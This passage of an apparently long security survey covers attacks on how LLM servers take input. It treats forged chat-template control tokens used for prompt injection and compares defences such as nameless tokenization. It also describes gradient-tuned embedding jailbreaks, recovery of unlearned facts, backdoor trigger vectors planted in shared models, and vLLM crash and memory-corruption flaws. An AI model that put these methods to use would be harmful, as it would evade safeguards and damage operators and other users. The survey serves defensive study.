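| None (standard tokenization) | 6.8 | 20.0 | 6.4 | 0.8 | 8.5 |
| Deleted | 0.0 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| Replaced by placeholder | 0.0 | 9.2 | 32.8 | 50.0 | 23.0 |
| Look-alike characters | 0.0 | 9.2 | 39.6 | 47.6 | 24.1 |
| Nameless tokenization | 74.0 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 41.6 | 59.9 |

Standard tokenization does badly because a model can normally write a control string only by producing the reserved token, which may end its turn. The sanitizers score zero on copying because the original characters never reach the model. Nameless tokenization leads because it does well on copying and naming, but it does worse than the placeholder and the look-alikes on blacking out.

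How much this matters depends on how often such strings occur, which the probe does not measure. They seem to be rare in office work. Zhan and colleagues applied their tokenizer-level defence to 545 tool outputs from AgentDojo's banking, messaging and travel tasks. No tokens changed, so none of the outputs can have contained a control string that the tokenizer would have converted. Those outputs are simulated, though, and a coding assistant working on chat software would encounter control strings far more often.

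### Nameless tokenization

The method called nameless tokenization gives control tokens a reserved ID and a vector but no written form that the tokenizer will recognise in a message. It has three steps:

1. Copy the tokenizer, empty its table of control strings and remove the component that adds markers to the beginning or end of a text. The copy keeps the vocabulary and the merge rules.
2. Fill in the chat template with a placeholder where each message belongs. Cut the result wherever the template wrote a control string, and insert the reserved ID directly.
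3. Put the messages back and use the altered copy to encode each stretch between control tokens, with template text and message text together.

Step 2 is safe because no user text is present when the program looks for control strings. Step 3 encodes template and message text together because encoding them separately and then joining the results could produce a non-canonical sequence. On prompts without attacks, the method always produced exactly the standard tokens for all five model families that Yang and colleagues tested.

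In the toy example, the altered copy no longer recognises the marker the user typed, so it encodes the marker's characters as ordinary text. The only reserved IDs in the prompt are the 6 and the 7 that the server inserted.

Merge rules can output only the entries they were built to output, so if a reserved ID was available only through the table, no text can produce it once the table is empty. Yang and colleagues tested this by generating 16,415 altered control strings, with changes of case, inserted spaces, invisible characters and alternative Unicode forms. With no defence, 27.3 per cent of them put a reserved ID into the prompt. With split_special_tokens on, 5.1 per cent did, and 18.3 per cent did on Qwen3.8-27B. Nameless tokenization and the string filters both let none through, so the test shows an advantage for nameless tokenization over the library setting but not over the filters,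 which differ from it in what they do to the text.

Zhan and colleagues built nearly the same encoder, also by removing the step that matches control strings, but they encode each untrusted passage separately. In a comparison with standard tokenization, this made Qwen3-8B prompts at most one token longer and left Llama-3.1 prompts the same length. The agent completed 69.0 per cent of its tasks with the defence and 64.9 per cent without it, a difference within the experiment's noise.

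They also describe a faulty shortcut, in which a programmer bypasses the table by calling the merge rules directly. This skips the steps that prepare text for the rules, so the encoder drops leading spaces, loses some accents and returns nothing for emoji. A programmer could miss these errors because the control strings they would use as a test contain only plain characters, which the shortcut handles correctly.

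Some tokenizers need more than an empty table. Kimi-K2, an open-weight model, has five tool markers whose IDs lie inside the ordinary vocabulary, where the merge rules might produce them. The guarantee as Yang and colleagues describe it does not cover this case, and none of the five models in the nameless tokenization experiments came from this family. Zhan and colleagues handle it by listing all the ways to segment the text, removing those that use a reserved ID, and taking the shortest of the rest. At least one always remains because the vocabulary contains a token for every byte. The shortest segmentation may differ from the one the merge rules would choose, so ordinary text may reach the model in a non-canonical tokenization.

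### When removing the ID helps the attacker

No tokenizer fix lowered the success rate of every attack. The next table gives average attack success rates, in per cent, for forgeries inside the user's message when the system message stated only the task. The first two rows cover five models, and the last row covers the two whose templates have a tool role.

| What the attacker forges | No remedy | Deleted | Placeholder | Look-alikes | Nameless |
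|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User turn | 99.9 | 74.6 | 77.8 | 94.7 | 92.8 |
| System turn | 46.9 | 64.5 | 61.8 | 59.7 | 68.0 |
| Tool result | 33.1 | 34.0 | 64.4 | 23.8 | 7.4 |

All four remedies made forged system turns more successful, nameless tokenization most of all, because the instruction stays in the prompt as part of the user's message.

The average combines increases on some models with decreases on others. With nameless tokenization, the success rate rose from 8.8 to 51.7 per cent on Gemma-4-31B, from zero to 27.0 per cent on Ministral-3-8B, and steeply on Llama-3.1-8B. A forged system turn with genuine IDs had mostly failed on these three models. On Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-OSS-20B it had succeeded every time, and removing the IDs lowered the rate to 71.3 and 99.0 per cent respectively.

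Forged system turns and forged tool results both failed completely on Ministral-3-8B, but when the placeholder replaced their markers, both succeeded in 76.7 per cent of cases. Yang and colleagues do not explain this strange effect. The sanitizers' effects are evidently hard to predict without testing the model in question.

The same reversal occurred on a model trained to separate instructions from data. Yang and colleagues examined two such training methods. In one of them, instructional segment embedding, the model receives an extra vector that labels the role of each part of the prompt. On this model, nameless tokenization cut the success rate of forged user turns from 26.0 to 2.0 per cent but raised that of forged system turns from 20.6 to 63.2 per cent.

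Operators still have a reason to turn the parsing off, since removing the IDs weakened forged system turns in tool results. Yang and colleagues also give no figures for forged system turns under their defensive system message, where removing IDs otherwise helped most, so the increase might be smaller there.

The second limit affects tool results too. An attacker whose markers no longer become reserved IDs can look for other spellings that work. Zhan and colleagues simulated this by trying 115 to 133 spellings per model on one set of cases and testing the best on another set.

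| Model | Best attack without the defence | Best of six simple respellings, with the defence | Best after search, with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7% | 74.9% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0% | 52.8% | 92.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0% | 26.3% | 70.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 33.0% | 72.6% |

On all the models except Qwen3-8B, the best spelling replaced each marker with an ordinary token whose embedding is close to the reserved token's. Anyone can type these tokens, and no tokenizer setting removes them because they are normal vocabulary. Finding them requires a copy of the embedding matrix and many trials, which is a modest obstacle for an open-weight model. Separate encoding therefore stops the simplest attack, copying the published template, but gives much less protection against an attacker who prepares for a particular model.

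### What servers and closed providers do

Current serving software appears to let control-token strings through by default. Zhan and colleagues put six chat and tool markers into user messages and tool results on vLLM 0.11.0, and each one reached the model as its reserved ID. Typed image markers can also cause an error in the server, according to *vLLM Vulnerable to Remote DoS via Special-Token Placeholders*, an entry in Vulners' database of software flaws.

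llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, has a mechanism for keeping the two kinds of text apart. Its template engine produces a list of pieces, each with a flag that shows whether the text came from the user. The server can then parse control strings only in the pieces that did not. The documentation says how to switch the marking on and that the server can use it, but not whether the server does so by default.

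When a template splits or joins strings, the engine flags the result as user text only if every part was flagged. A template that joined a user's words to its own this way would therefore produce text that the server treats as trusted. Plain concatenation avoids this by keeping the parts separate. The documentation also lists two ordinary side effects. A template that builds a marker out of the role name in a request no longer works, because the role name counts as user input. A space that the template puts before a message also becomes a separate token instead of being joined to the first word as usual, so the model receives slightly different tokens from those it was trained on.

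Much less is known about closed providers, and most of it is old. Nicholas Carlini (2023), in *Little Bobby ‹|endoftext|›*, found that GPT-4 behaved as if the end-of-document string were absent when he typed it. When he got the model to write the string itself, the answer broke off and unrelated text about obesity followed. Checks on the user's message can't prevent this, because the model produces the reserved token. Carlini guessed that OpenAI's server stopped an answer only at the token that ends a conversation, so generation continued past the token that ends a document. He reported the fault to OpenAI, which said it was not worried about anyone exploiting it.

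A year later Karpathy found that ChatGPT could not repeat the same string back to him. He thought that at best the service deleted it. In *Special characters causing text loss issues*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a customer reports that any text between certain marker symbols never reaches the model and disappears from the displayed prompt when the page is refreshed. A reply says the service does this to keep users' text from becoming special tokens. These reports are consistent with deletion before tokenization, the remedy that lost the most content in the delimiter probe. But they are outside observations of older models, and OpenAI has not confirmed them. A provider can also refuse the request. Zhan and colleagues mention that tiktoken, OpenAI's tokenizer library, has a setting for rejecting text that contains reserved strings.

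Companies that host open-weight models for others are no easier to examine. Zhan and colleagues compared their results on Qwen3-8B with those in *ChatInject*, which used a hosted service. The forged template succeeded in 84.8 per cent of direct-harm cases on their own server and in 65.9 per cent on the hosted one. The provider could have caused this difference by splitting the template's markers into ordinary tokens. But the plain-text attack, which contains no markers, also succeeded less often on the hosted service (10.7 per cent against 20.4 per cent), and splitting markers cannot explain that.

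## Inputs supplied as vectors

A caller who sends token IDs to Llama-3.1-8B can choose among about 128,000 rows of the embedding matrix for each position, but one who sends prompt embeddings can set all 4,096 numbers at each position to any values. The sample prompt in NVIDIA's quick-start guide for Dynamo is ten rows of random numbers.

Callers have much more freedom when they supply vectors than when they supply token IDs. Choosing one token out of 128,000 conveys about 17 bits of information, while a vector of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits.

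Searching for an attack is also easier with vectors than with tokens. Suppose an attacker wants the model to begin its answer to a harmful request with a compliant phrase. The probability of that phrase changes smoothly with every number in the input, so the attacker can calculate the gradient, which gives the direction to move each number to make the phrase more probable. The attacker moves all the numbers a little, recalculates and repeats. With tokens, following the gradient usually leads to a point between rows of the embedding table, where there is no token. The attacker has to pick a real row and run the model again to check whether the change helped.

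The attacker's goal fits in one formula:

minimise over A: −log p(y | X, A)

X holds the vectors of the request, A is a block of extra rows the attacker adds, and y is the start of the response the attacker wants. The model's weights stay fixed.

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of search on the seven-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2 in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*. The model gave the desired opening for every request in a standard set of harmful requests, after 8.8 steps on average. Searches over tokens took orders of magnitude longer. Some answers then broke down into repetitions of one phrase, so a compliant opening did not guarantee a useful answer.

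The resulting vectors do not correspond to words. An operator could look up the nearest token to each one, but that token may not have the same effect on the model. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024) uses this to protect a company's system prompt. It replaces the prompt with tuned vectors that make the model behave in much the same way, and reports that an adversary in realistic scenarios could not extract anything meaningful about the original wording. Tuned vectors thus hide text better than the plain look-up in NVIDIA's privacy example.

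### Soft Prompt Threats

*Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) reports the fullest early test, which is now mainly of historical interest because its models date from 2023. The researchers attacked the seven-billion-weight versions of Llama 2, Vicuna, Mistral and the guard model Llama Guard. They used about 520 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of refusals.

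Tuning vectors separately for each request gave a success rate of 100 per cent on every model except Vicuna, where the lowest rate was 99.4 per cent. A request counted as a success if any answer produced during the search complied. On Llama 2, counting only the first answer that began with the desired opening gave a rate of 68.5 per cent in one configuration.

A single block of vectors could also work for many requests. A block tuned on half of the requests succeeded on close to 100 per cent of the other half, by the same generous count. A classifier for toxic language rated the answers of three of the four models as significantly more toxic under attack. The classifier often missed subtler harm, and nobody checked whether the instructions in the answers were correct.

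They also compared the attack with fine-tuning Llama 2 to stop refusing. They tuned the vectors on a quarter of the harmful requests, fine-tuned the model on Anthropic's collection of attempts to make a model misbehave, and tested both methods on the other three quarters of the harmful requests. Fine-tuning reached 88.8 per cent after 50 steps. The vectors matched this after 30 steps and reached 93.6 per cent after 90. Tuning them used a quarter of the memory that fine-tuning did and required no examples of harmful answers.

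### Recovering deleted knowledge

Some developers try to remove particular facts from a trained model, a process called unlearning. Schwinn and colleagues examined a version of Llama 2 whose developers had fine-tuned it to forget the Harry Potter books. They wrote 55 questions about the books and tuned the added vectors to make the model begin its replies with affirmative phrases that did not contain the answers.

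| Model and method | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Original Llama 2, asked once | 34.5% |
| Unlearned model, asked once | 3.6% |
| Unlearned model, 100 random answers per question | 27.8% |
| Unlearned model, best vectors, output of last layer | 25.5% |
| Unlearned model, best vectors, output of all layers | 30.9% |
| Unlearned model, vectors and repeated sampling | 38.2% |

The last four rows count a question as answered if any of several attempts was right, which makes their results look better relative to the first two rows. Asking an unlearned model a hundred times recovered about as much as supplying vectors did, and any customer with text access can do that. Reading answers from intermediate layers also requires access to the model's internals, which a hosted service would not normally give.

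The researchers proposed using these attacks to audit unlearning. They reasoned that if vectors can bring a fact back, the developer has not removed it. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this reasoning on a benchmark of facts about invented authors. They measured how many added vectors it took to make a model produce a given answer word for word. Llama 2 needed an average of 2.95 vectors after training on the invented facts, and between 3.06 and 3.40 after unlearning, depending on which of seven methods was used. A copy that had never seen the facts needed 3.07. None of the differences was statistically significant.

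They then tuned vectors to produce random strings, which no model can have memorised. One vector was enough to produce 150 characters, and ten produced more than 400. Each character came from a set of 94, so 150 of them amount to about 1,000 bits, a small fraction of what one vector can hold. Because the vectors can carry the answer into the model, producing the answer does not prove that the model had memorised it.

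The criticism is decisive against an audit that tunes the vectors towards the text it is looking for. It applies less directly to the Harry Potter test, where the target openings did not include the answers. Vectors tuned on a quarter of the questions also produced correct answers to 28.6 per cent of the rest, and they can hardly have contained those answers. But Schwinn and colleagues had no control like the one in the later study, which gave a model not trained on the books the same number of attempts, so we can't tell how much of the recovery was guesswork.

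A sounder audit would use general openings, hold back some questions for testing and include that control. Baser and colleagues recovered deleted facts with unusual tokenizations, which avoid much of the problem because choosing where to split a question leaves far less room to put the answer into the input.

### Newer attacks and training against them

Later open models are not obviously harder to attack. Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Circumventing Safety Alignment in Large Language Models Through Embedding Space Toxicity Attenuation*, weakened the dimensions that seemed to signal toxicity in the embeddings of harmful requests. Their average attack success rate was 88.61 per cent on five open models, and 77.39 per cent where instruction tuning had included extra safety measures.

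Developers can also train models on vector inputs. In adversarial training, they search for inputs that make the model misbehave and teach it to refuse them. Searching for text takes a lot of computation, so since 2024 researchers have often searched for vectors instead, a method called continuous adversarial training. According to *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026), this method considerably improves resistance to text attacks and takes orders of magnitude less computation. Later variants mix in some text attacks or, as *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) describes, alter the model's intermediate layers as well as its input.

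At each training step, the developer looks for the change to a harmful request's vectors that most favours a harmful answer. The change δ at each position i has a size limit,

‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε,

where ε is a radius the developer chooses. The developer then adjusts the weights so that the model prefers a refusal to the harmful answer on the altered request, while a second objective preserves its answers to ordinary requests.

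In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) offer an explanation of why this helps against attacks written in text, based on a much simplified transformer that learns linear regression from examples in its prompt. They prove an upper limit on the model's error under attack and show that the limit falls as ε grows. The limit also depends on the embedding matrix, which should not stretch any direction too much or too little, so they added a penalty that evens out the stretching. In tests on six real models against six common jailbreaks, the penalty improved the balance between resistance and usefulness.

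The proof is suggestive at best, because a linear regression model is very different from a chat assistant. The experiments show that vector training protects against attackers who send text, whose vectors are always rows of the embedding matrix. A customer who sends prompt embeddings need not stay within the radius used in training, and *Soft Prompt Threats* deliberately set no such limit. Its attack also added new vectors to the request, whereas the training above alters the request's existing vectors. Schwinn and colleagues did not study how large a change their attack needed, so it remains uncertain how much protection a given radius would offer against it.

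An operator could reject any vector that is more than a set distance from every row of the embedding matrix. This would probably also block customers who alter their vectors for privacy, because an altered vector that stayed close to its original row would be easy to decode.

### Does the attacker already hold the weights?

For an attacker working on a private copy of a model, vector attacks add little to the risk of publishing the weights. Calculating the gradient requires the weights, and someone who has them can retrain the model to stop refusing. Schwinn and colleagues argue that vector attacks take less computation than fine-tuning, but in their comparison both methods took fewer than a hundred steps, so few attackers would have enough computing power for only one of them.

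The objection is weaker when the attacker has the weights but someone else runs the server. The attacker can tune vectors on a private copy of an open model and send them to a hosted one. This gives the attacker access to the operator's computing power and perhaps its tools or data, which retraining a private copy would not.

Rafay, which sells software for running shared model services, describes one such service, an arrangement with the privacy company Protopia AI. A proxy on the customer's own network turns text into altered vectors, and the operator runs a version of vLLM that accepts them. The customer can send vectors but has no control over the server's weights. Protopia AI's *Nvidia Nemotron-3-Super-120B-FP8 Stained Glass Enabled*, a listing on Amazon's software marketplace, packages a large open model in a similar way. Buyers deploy their own copy, so the caller and the operator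 will often be the same organisation.

In the marketplace product, the server also encrypts each token of the answer as the model generates it. According to Protopia AI, the full answer never exists as readable text on the host. An operator who could not read prompts and relied on checking answers instead would lose that check too. These are the vendors' own descriptions, and they report no attacks. vLLM's warning to accept vectors only from trusted users concerns crashes, so an operator who fixed that fault might wrongly conclude that the feature was safe for everyone.

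Whether the vectors work on the hosted model depends on how closely it is related to the attacker's copy. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, start with two simple networks that give the same output for every input but represent the input internally in different coordinates. An attack on the input itself works equally well on both. An attack on the internal representation usually does not, because a direction that is harmful in one network's coordinates is arbitrary in the other's. If the coordinates differ by a random rotation in H dimensions, the average size of the transferred effect, as a share of the original, is about

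√(2/(πH)).

With 4,096 dimensions this is 1.2 per cent, and the effect is as likely to help the defender as the attacker. The researchers acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation, but their experiments fit the prediction. They tuned vectors on each of eight language models and tried them on others that use vectors of the same length, where the vectors mostly did not increase harmful output.

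Vectors did transfer between fine-tuned versions of the same model. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with three billion weights on three datasets and saved 13 versions along the way. Vectors tuned on one version consistently worked on the others, often as well as on the original version they were tuned on. The internal representations of these versions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for unrelated models.

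The strongest reply to the objection is that a company that fine-tunes an open model and keeps the new weights private may still be exposed, because an attacker can prepare vectors on the public original. But the evidence comes from one small model family with at most 800 steps of fine-tuning, and the attacks varied greatly in strength from run to run. The researchers also ran all the models themselves, so the experiment did not include a host's system prompt or other safeguards.

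### Vectors hidden in shared models

Tuned vectors can also affect people who only type text. Many users download models that a third party has compressed or fine-tuned. In March 2024 the official Llama 2 chat model had 1.4 million downloads, and one user's compressed version had almost 250,000. *SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models* (Yang, Backes and colleagues, 2024) showed how such a third party could plant a vector. The attacker tunes it on a private copy of the model, writes it into the embedding matrix as the row of a rare token, and publishes the altered model, which behaves normally until that token appears in a prompt.

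The tests covered four models with 7 or 13 billion weights. A token vector tuned on only ten examples made Vicuna-7B output a chosen sentence for 999 of 1,000 test prompts. With a second vector, the same model refused only 4 of 100 harmful questions. A third made Mistral reveal its system prompt word for word in 98 of 100 cases.

The attack in this case harms the downloader or the downloader's customers, even though the attacker holds the weights and could have fine-tuned a hidden behaviour into them instead. The vector method also changes very little of the file. All the other weights stay the same, so prompts without the token get exactly the answers the original would give.

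The small change may also help the downloader, who can compare the embedding matrix with the official one row by row. This is harder for compressed versions, because compression slightly alters many of the numbers. Checking prompts for unusual token sequences would not help if the attacker chose a trigger that can be typed, because the tokenizer would encode it normally.

### Images and audio

Images also reach a language model as vectors, but the sender controls only the pixels. In many models that accept images, an encoder turns the pixels into lists of numbers, and a smaller network called a projector converts these into vectors of the length the language model expects. Audio is usually processed in a similar way. The encoder and projector therefore determine which vectors a sender can produce.

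Gradient-based attacks still work on images because an attacker with the weights can trace each pixel's effect through the encoder. According to Schwinn and colleagues' 2023 paper, image attacks succeeded at a time when the available text attacks struggled. Image attacks also need no special interface, so an attacker who cannot send vectors can put a picture on a web page.

The extra step seems to limit how well attacks transfer between models. Two earlier teams had found that images tuned to jailbreak some models had little or no effect on others, even when an image was tuned against eight models at once. Gupta and colleagues investigated why, using 16 models from one research suite that pairs various image encoders with various language models. They first tuned strings of text on two models at a time and tried them on the other 14. Success rates ranged from zero to 100 per cent, so text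 attacks could transfer between these models.

They then skipped the encoder and projector and tuned the vectors that enter the language model. These attacks did transfer. The researchers also compared how the models represented the same 100 images. Just after the projector, no two models had closely similar representations, but by the final layer, models built on the same language model did. They conclude that image attacks don't transfer because the projector turns the same picture into different vectors in each model.

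On this evidence, the encoder makes an attacker's choice of model matter more but gives little protection to an operator who serves an unmodified open model. The study covered only models with a separate projector, not those that process images and text in a single network from the start, and it did not test audio.

Some servers let callers skip the encoder. In *Issue: Unable to pass precomputed image embeddings to vLLM*, a thread on vLLM's forum, a user started the server with an option that accepts precomputed image vectors and had trouble only when sending several images at once. If such an interface accepts post-projector vectors, the caller can choose them as freely as prompt embeddings, and the obstacle to transfer that Gupta and colleagues identified no longer applies.

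## Server failures caused by malformed tokens and tensors

The attacks described so far make the model give an answer that its developers did not want, while the server keeps working normally. Direct inputs can also break the server. If an input crashes the program that runs the model, everyone who shares it loses service. If an input overwrites the program's memory, the attacker may be able to run commands on the machine. Training the model to refuse does not prevent either failure, because the fault is in the software around the model.

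Plain text rarely causes such failures, because later code can rely on the tokenizer to output only IDs from its vocabulary and on the look-up to return one row of d numbers for each ID. Sending token IDs directly removes the first guarantee, and sending embeddings removes both. Embeddings also arrive in a more complicated format. vLLM requires a tensor (an array of numbers) in the file format of PyTorch, the software library it runs on, so the server has to unpack a file that the caller created.

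### Embeddings that corrupt memory

PyTorch can save a tensor in dense or sparse form. The dense form lists every number, while the sparse form lists only the nonzero numbers, with the row and column of each. Suppose a sparse tensor has 3 rows and 4 columns and contains a 7 at row 2, column 1. To make it dense, PyTorch reserves space for 12 numbers, fills it with zeros and writes the 7 at row 2, column 1. If the file gives the row as 500, PyTorch may write the 7 far outside the reserved space, overwriting other data in memory.

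vLLM had this flaw, according to GitHub's *vLLM deserialization vulnerability leading to DoS and potential RCE* (2025), an advisory published that November. Its identifier in the public register of software flaws is CVE-2025-62164. vLLM checked that a submitted file held a tensor in one of three number formats, then made the tensor dense without checking the positions. PyTorch can check them, but not by default. The advisory attributes this to a change in PyTorch 2.8.0. OSV's *vLLM introduced enhanced protection for CVE-2025-62164* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, dates it to about version 2.0 and says the reason was speed.

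The flaw has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, based on an attacker being able to read data, change it and stop the server. The advisory describes running code on the server only as a possibility and does not demonstrate it. The score is also based on the attacker having some kind of account, while Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* describes the interface as unauthenticated. Both can be right, because the operator decides whether vLLM requires a key.

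The first fix, in version 0.11.1, protected only operators who did not use the feature. According to Miggo, a security company that examined the change, the developers put prompt embeddings behind one launch flag and image embeddings behind another instead of adding the missing check. Operators who turned on the prompt embeddings flag still ran the faulty code until version 0.13.0 added the check.

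OSV's entry described the gap in January 2026, but the remaining fault got its own identifier, CVE-2026-56340, only in June, according to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. Until then, the CVE record for the original flaw listed 0.11.1 as the fixed version, so an operator who followed only CVE records could have run 0.11.1 or 0.12.0 with embeddings enabled and believed the server was safe.

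In August 2026, NVD's *CVE-2026-73557 Detail* (2026) described a way to bypass the check. PyTorch has a single on-off setting for the check, which applies to the whole program. For each tensor, vLLM saved the current setting, turned the check on, unpacked the tensor and restored the saved setting. This works for one tensor at a time, but vLLM could unpack several from the same chat request simultaneously. The code for one tensor could then turn the check back off while PyTorch was still unpacking another.

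This fault first appeared in a test release of version 0.20.2 and lasted until 0.26.0. It probably arrived when vLLM began to accept embeddings in chat requests, since its manual for the release that added the check mentions only the Completions interface. The assessors scored the fault 6.3 on a newer scale, assuming that an attacker could cause only a limited loss of service.

### Wrong shapes and correct ones

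vLLM has also accepted precomputed image vectors since version 0.5.5, but at first it checked only how many dimensions the tensor had. A table with 3 rows and 4,096 columns has two dimensions, and so does one with 3 rows and 10 columns. The second table passes the check but does not fit into a prompt for a model whose vectors have 4,096 numbers. According to vLLM's *DoS via incorrect shape of multimodal embedding inputs* (2026), the engine crashed when it tried to copy such vectors in.

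Models that do not accept image vectors also crashed. Their code detected the bad input only inside the engine, where the error stopped the program for all users instead of returning a message to the sender.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-62372* (2025) shows that this flaw became public on the same day as the memory corruption flaw, and that the first remedy for both was to turn the two features off by default. vLLM's later advisory lists 0.14.0 as the patched version, again because turning the features off by default had not removed the cause.

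Validating tensors cannot prevent crashes caused by valid ones. In July 2026, OSV's *vLLM denial of service via prompt embeds on M-RoPE models* (2026) reported that a prompt consisting only of embeddings shut down the entire server if the model used M-RoPE. This position numbering method, common in models that accept images, gives each token coordinates for time, height and width instead of a single place in the sequence. The request triggered an assertion, a line of code that stops the program when a condition the developers expected always to hold is false. This probably happened because the position code needs token IDs to find the images in a prompt, and a prompt made only of embeddings contains no token IDs.

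Anyone with permission to use the Completions interface could send such a request. The fault was present from version 0.12.0 to 0.24.0, so an operator who upgraded to 0.13.0 for the memory check was still exposed. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55514* (2026) still contains the reporting form's sample sentence about running arbitrary code, which does not apply to this flaw.

vLLM's advice to enable embeddings only for trusted users is therefore sounder than the reason it gives, since neither the memory corruption nor the M-RoPE crash required a tensor of the wrong shape.

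### Token IDs outside the vocabulary

The toy vocabulary has IDs 0 to 7, so 8 and −1 select no row of the embedding matrix. vLLM can reject such IDs when a request arrives. In a GitHub bug report, a user who sent a picture and a question to Qwen-VL-Chat received an out-of-vocabulary error for token ID 151859. The user had sent no IDs, so the number must have come from the server's own processing. The user got no answer because of the check, but the server kept running.

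Checking the token IDs in a request does not catch invalid IDs that the server produces later. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the main model accepts or replaces them. According to NVD, certain combinations of valid requests made vLLM's replacement step output an ID equal to the vocabulary size, which is one more than the last valid ID (8 in the toy vocabulary). The server converted this ID to −1 and passed it to the drafting model, causing a GPU error that crashed the engine. OSV's *vLLM has Remote DoS via Invalid Recovered Token Reinjection* adds that the crash also cut off other users' requests. Version 0.24.0 fixed the fault.

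### Typed placeholders for missing images

Text interfaces are also vulnerable, because many tokenizers turn typed control strings into reserved IDs. *Token Injection*, a talk by Ding, Xu and colleagues at the security conference Black Hat Europe in December 2025, showed how to crash servers this way. Models that accept images use placeholder tokens to mark where an image's vectors belong. In vLLM, the code that numbers positions counted these placeholders and looked up an image size for each. If a user typed a placeholder without attaching an image, the list of sizes was empty and the look-up failed.

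According to the slides, one text message immediately crashed vLLM's engine. The advisory for this flaw, as reproduced by the security-software company Corgea, describes a milder result, in which the server returned an error and, in some deployments, a worker process stopped until someone restarted it. In TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's open-source serving software, the first message corrupted the program's state and the next one crashed its GPU process. A single message caused Ollama, a program for running models on personal computers, to try to access memory that did not belong to it and crash.

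*Token Injection* (2025), a Thinkst catalogue entry with the talk's abstract, reports that the team validated the attack on six serving frameworks (vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM, MLX, Ollama and Hugging Face TGI) and six platforms (NVIDIA NIM, Google Vertex AI, Azure AI Foundry, Hugging Face, Meta AI and OpenRouter). The slides also list SiliconFlow as a platform. According to the abstract, the attack can also interrupt chats and pollute a conversation's context, but the three cases the slides explain in detail are all crashes.

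| Recipient of the report | Reported | Status in the slides |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | August 2025 | Fixed |
| SGLang, TensorRT-LLM, Hugging Face TGI, Ollama | August 2025 | No response |
| MLX | August 2025 | "Not a vulnerability" |
| Google | July 2025 | Fixed |
| NVIDIA, Microsoft | August 2025 | Fixed |
| Meta | August 2025 | "Self-DoS" |

Meta's answer presumably means that only the sender lost service, which would make the fault a nuisance. If the same message stops a server for everyone, it is an attack on the other users.

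The entry for vLLM may understate the problem. MITRE's *vLLM* (2026), the official record of the flaw, was published in May 2026 and lists every version from 0.6.1 up to, but not including, 0.20.0 as affected. The slides may refer to a partial repair.

This attack requires no token or vector interface, so more people could carry it out than could exploit the embedding flaws. In principle, someone could plant a placeholder in a web page that an agent reads, and so crash a server without an account on it. Ding and colleagues sent their messages directly and did not test this.

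They recommend removing control strings from users' text. They also estimate that almost no open-source models use the existing library setting that encodes control strings as ordinary text. According to one slide, serving frameworks fail to start when this setting is on.

### The assumption that input came from text

Most of these faults arose because developers wrote the code for inputs that the server had produced from text and attached images, and parts of it still relied on properties of those inputs after the server began to accept others. For example, every image placeholder had an image when only the server inserted placeholders, but this stopped being true once the tokenizer converted placeholders that users typed.

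The table lists the conditions that failed, with severity scores from two versions of the same scoring system. The versions give different scores for the same flaw, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Flaw in vLLM | Condition that failed | Affected versions | Version 3.1 score | Version 4.0 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-62164 | Every number's position lies inside its tensor | 0.10.2 to before 0.11.1 | 8.8 | – |
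| CVE-2026-56340 | The same, with embeddings switched on | 0.10.2 to before 0.13.0 | 7.5 | – |
| CVE-2026-73557 | The check stays on while a tensor is unpacking | 0.20.2rc0 to before 0.26.0 | – | 6.3 |
| CVE-2025-62372 | Image vectors have the length the model expects | 0.5.5 to before 0.11.1 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| CVE-2026-55514 | Every prompt has token IDs (probable) | 0.12.0 to before 0.24.0 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
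| CVE-2026-44222 | Every image placeholder has an image | 0.6.1 to before 0.20.0 | 6.5 | – |
| Invalid ID in speculative decoding | Every ID the server produces is in the vocabulary | Before 0.24.0 | 7.5 | – |

The severity score of 7.5 for CVE-2026-56340 is based only on loss of service, although NVD's description still mentions possible memory corruption. The January advisory for the same fault still lists the original score of 8.8.

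The speculative decoding fault does not fit this explanation, because the bad ID came from inside the server. The flaws reported in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) do not fit it either. The paper's program, GRIEF, sends a server many valid requests at once and varies their timing. After eight hours each on vLLM and SGLang with a small Qwen model, it had found 15 apparent vulnerabilities, and developers confirmed ten of them.

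In one case, cached data from one user's request leaked into another's, so the second user received a wrong value copied from the first. In another, an unusual but valid request made other users wait 1,361 times longer for the first token, then stalled their requests completely. Checking the format of each request individually would not have prevented either failure.

The leak between users is especially significant because Ding and colleagues had searched for a similar problem without finding one. Their program sent varied requests and checked whether one user could read or manipulate another's conversation. They cautioned that it could observe the servers only from outside, whereas GRIEF could also read signals such as events in the server's cache.

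### Reported attacks

The public records of the vLLM flaws in the table do not report any attacks by hostile users. In MITRE's *VLLM deserialization vulnerability leading to DoS and potential RCE* (2025), CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, entered "none" under exploitation for the memory corruption. It did the same for the typed placeholders, and in MITRE's records of the image shape error and the way around the check. Ding and colleagues produced the failures on commercial platforms in their own tests.

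These entries are weak evidence that nobody has used the flaws. CISA made them within four days of publication, before many attacks could have come to light. It also enters "poc" when a working demonstration is public, as CIRCL's *vllm-project vllm OpenAI-compatible Serving Path denial of service* (2026) shows for another vLLM flaw. The Black Hat slides contain a complete working request for the typed placeholders, but CISA entered "none" for them.

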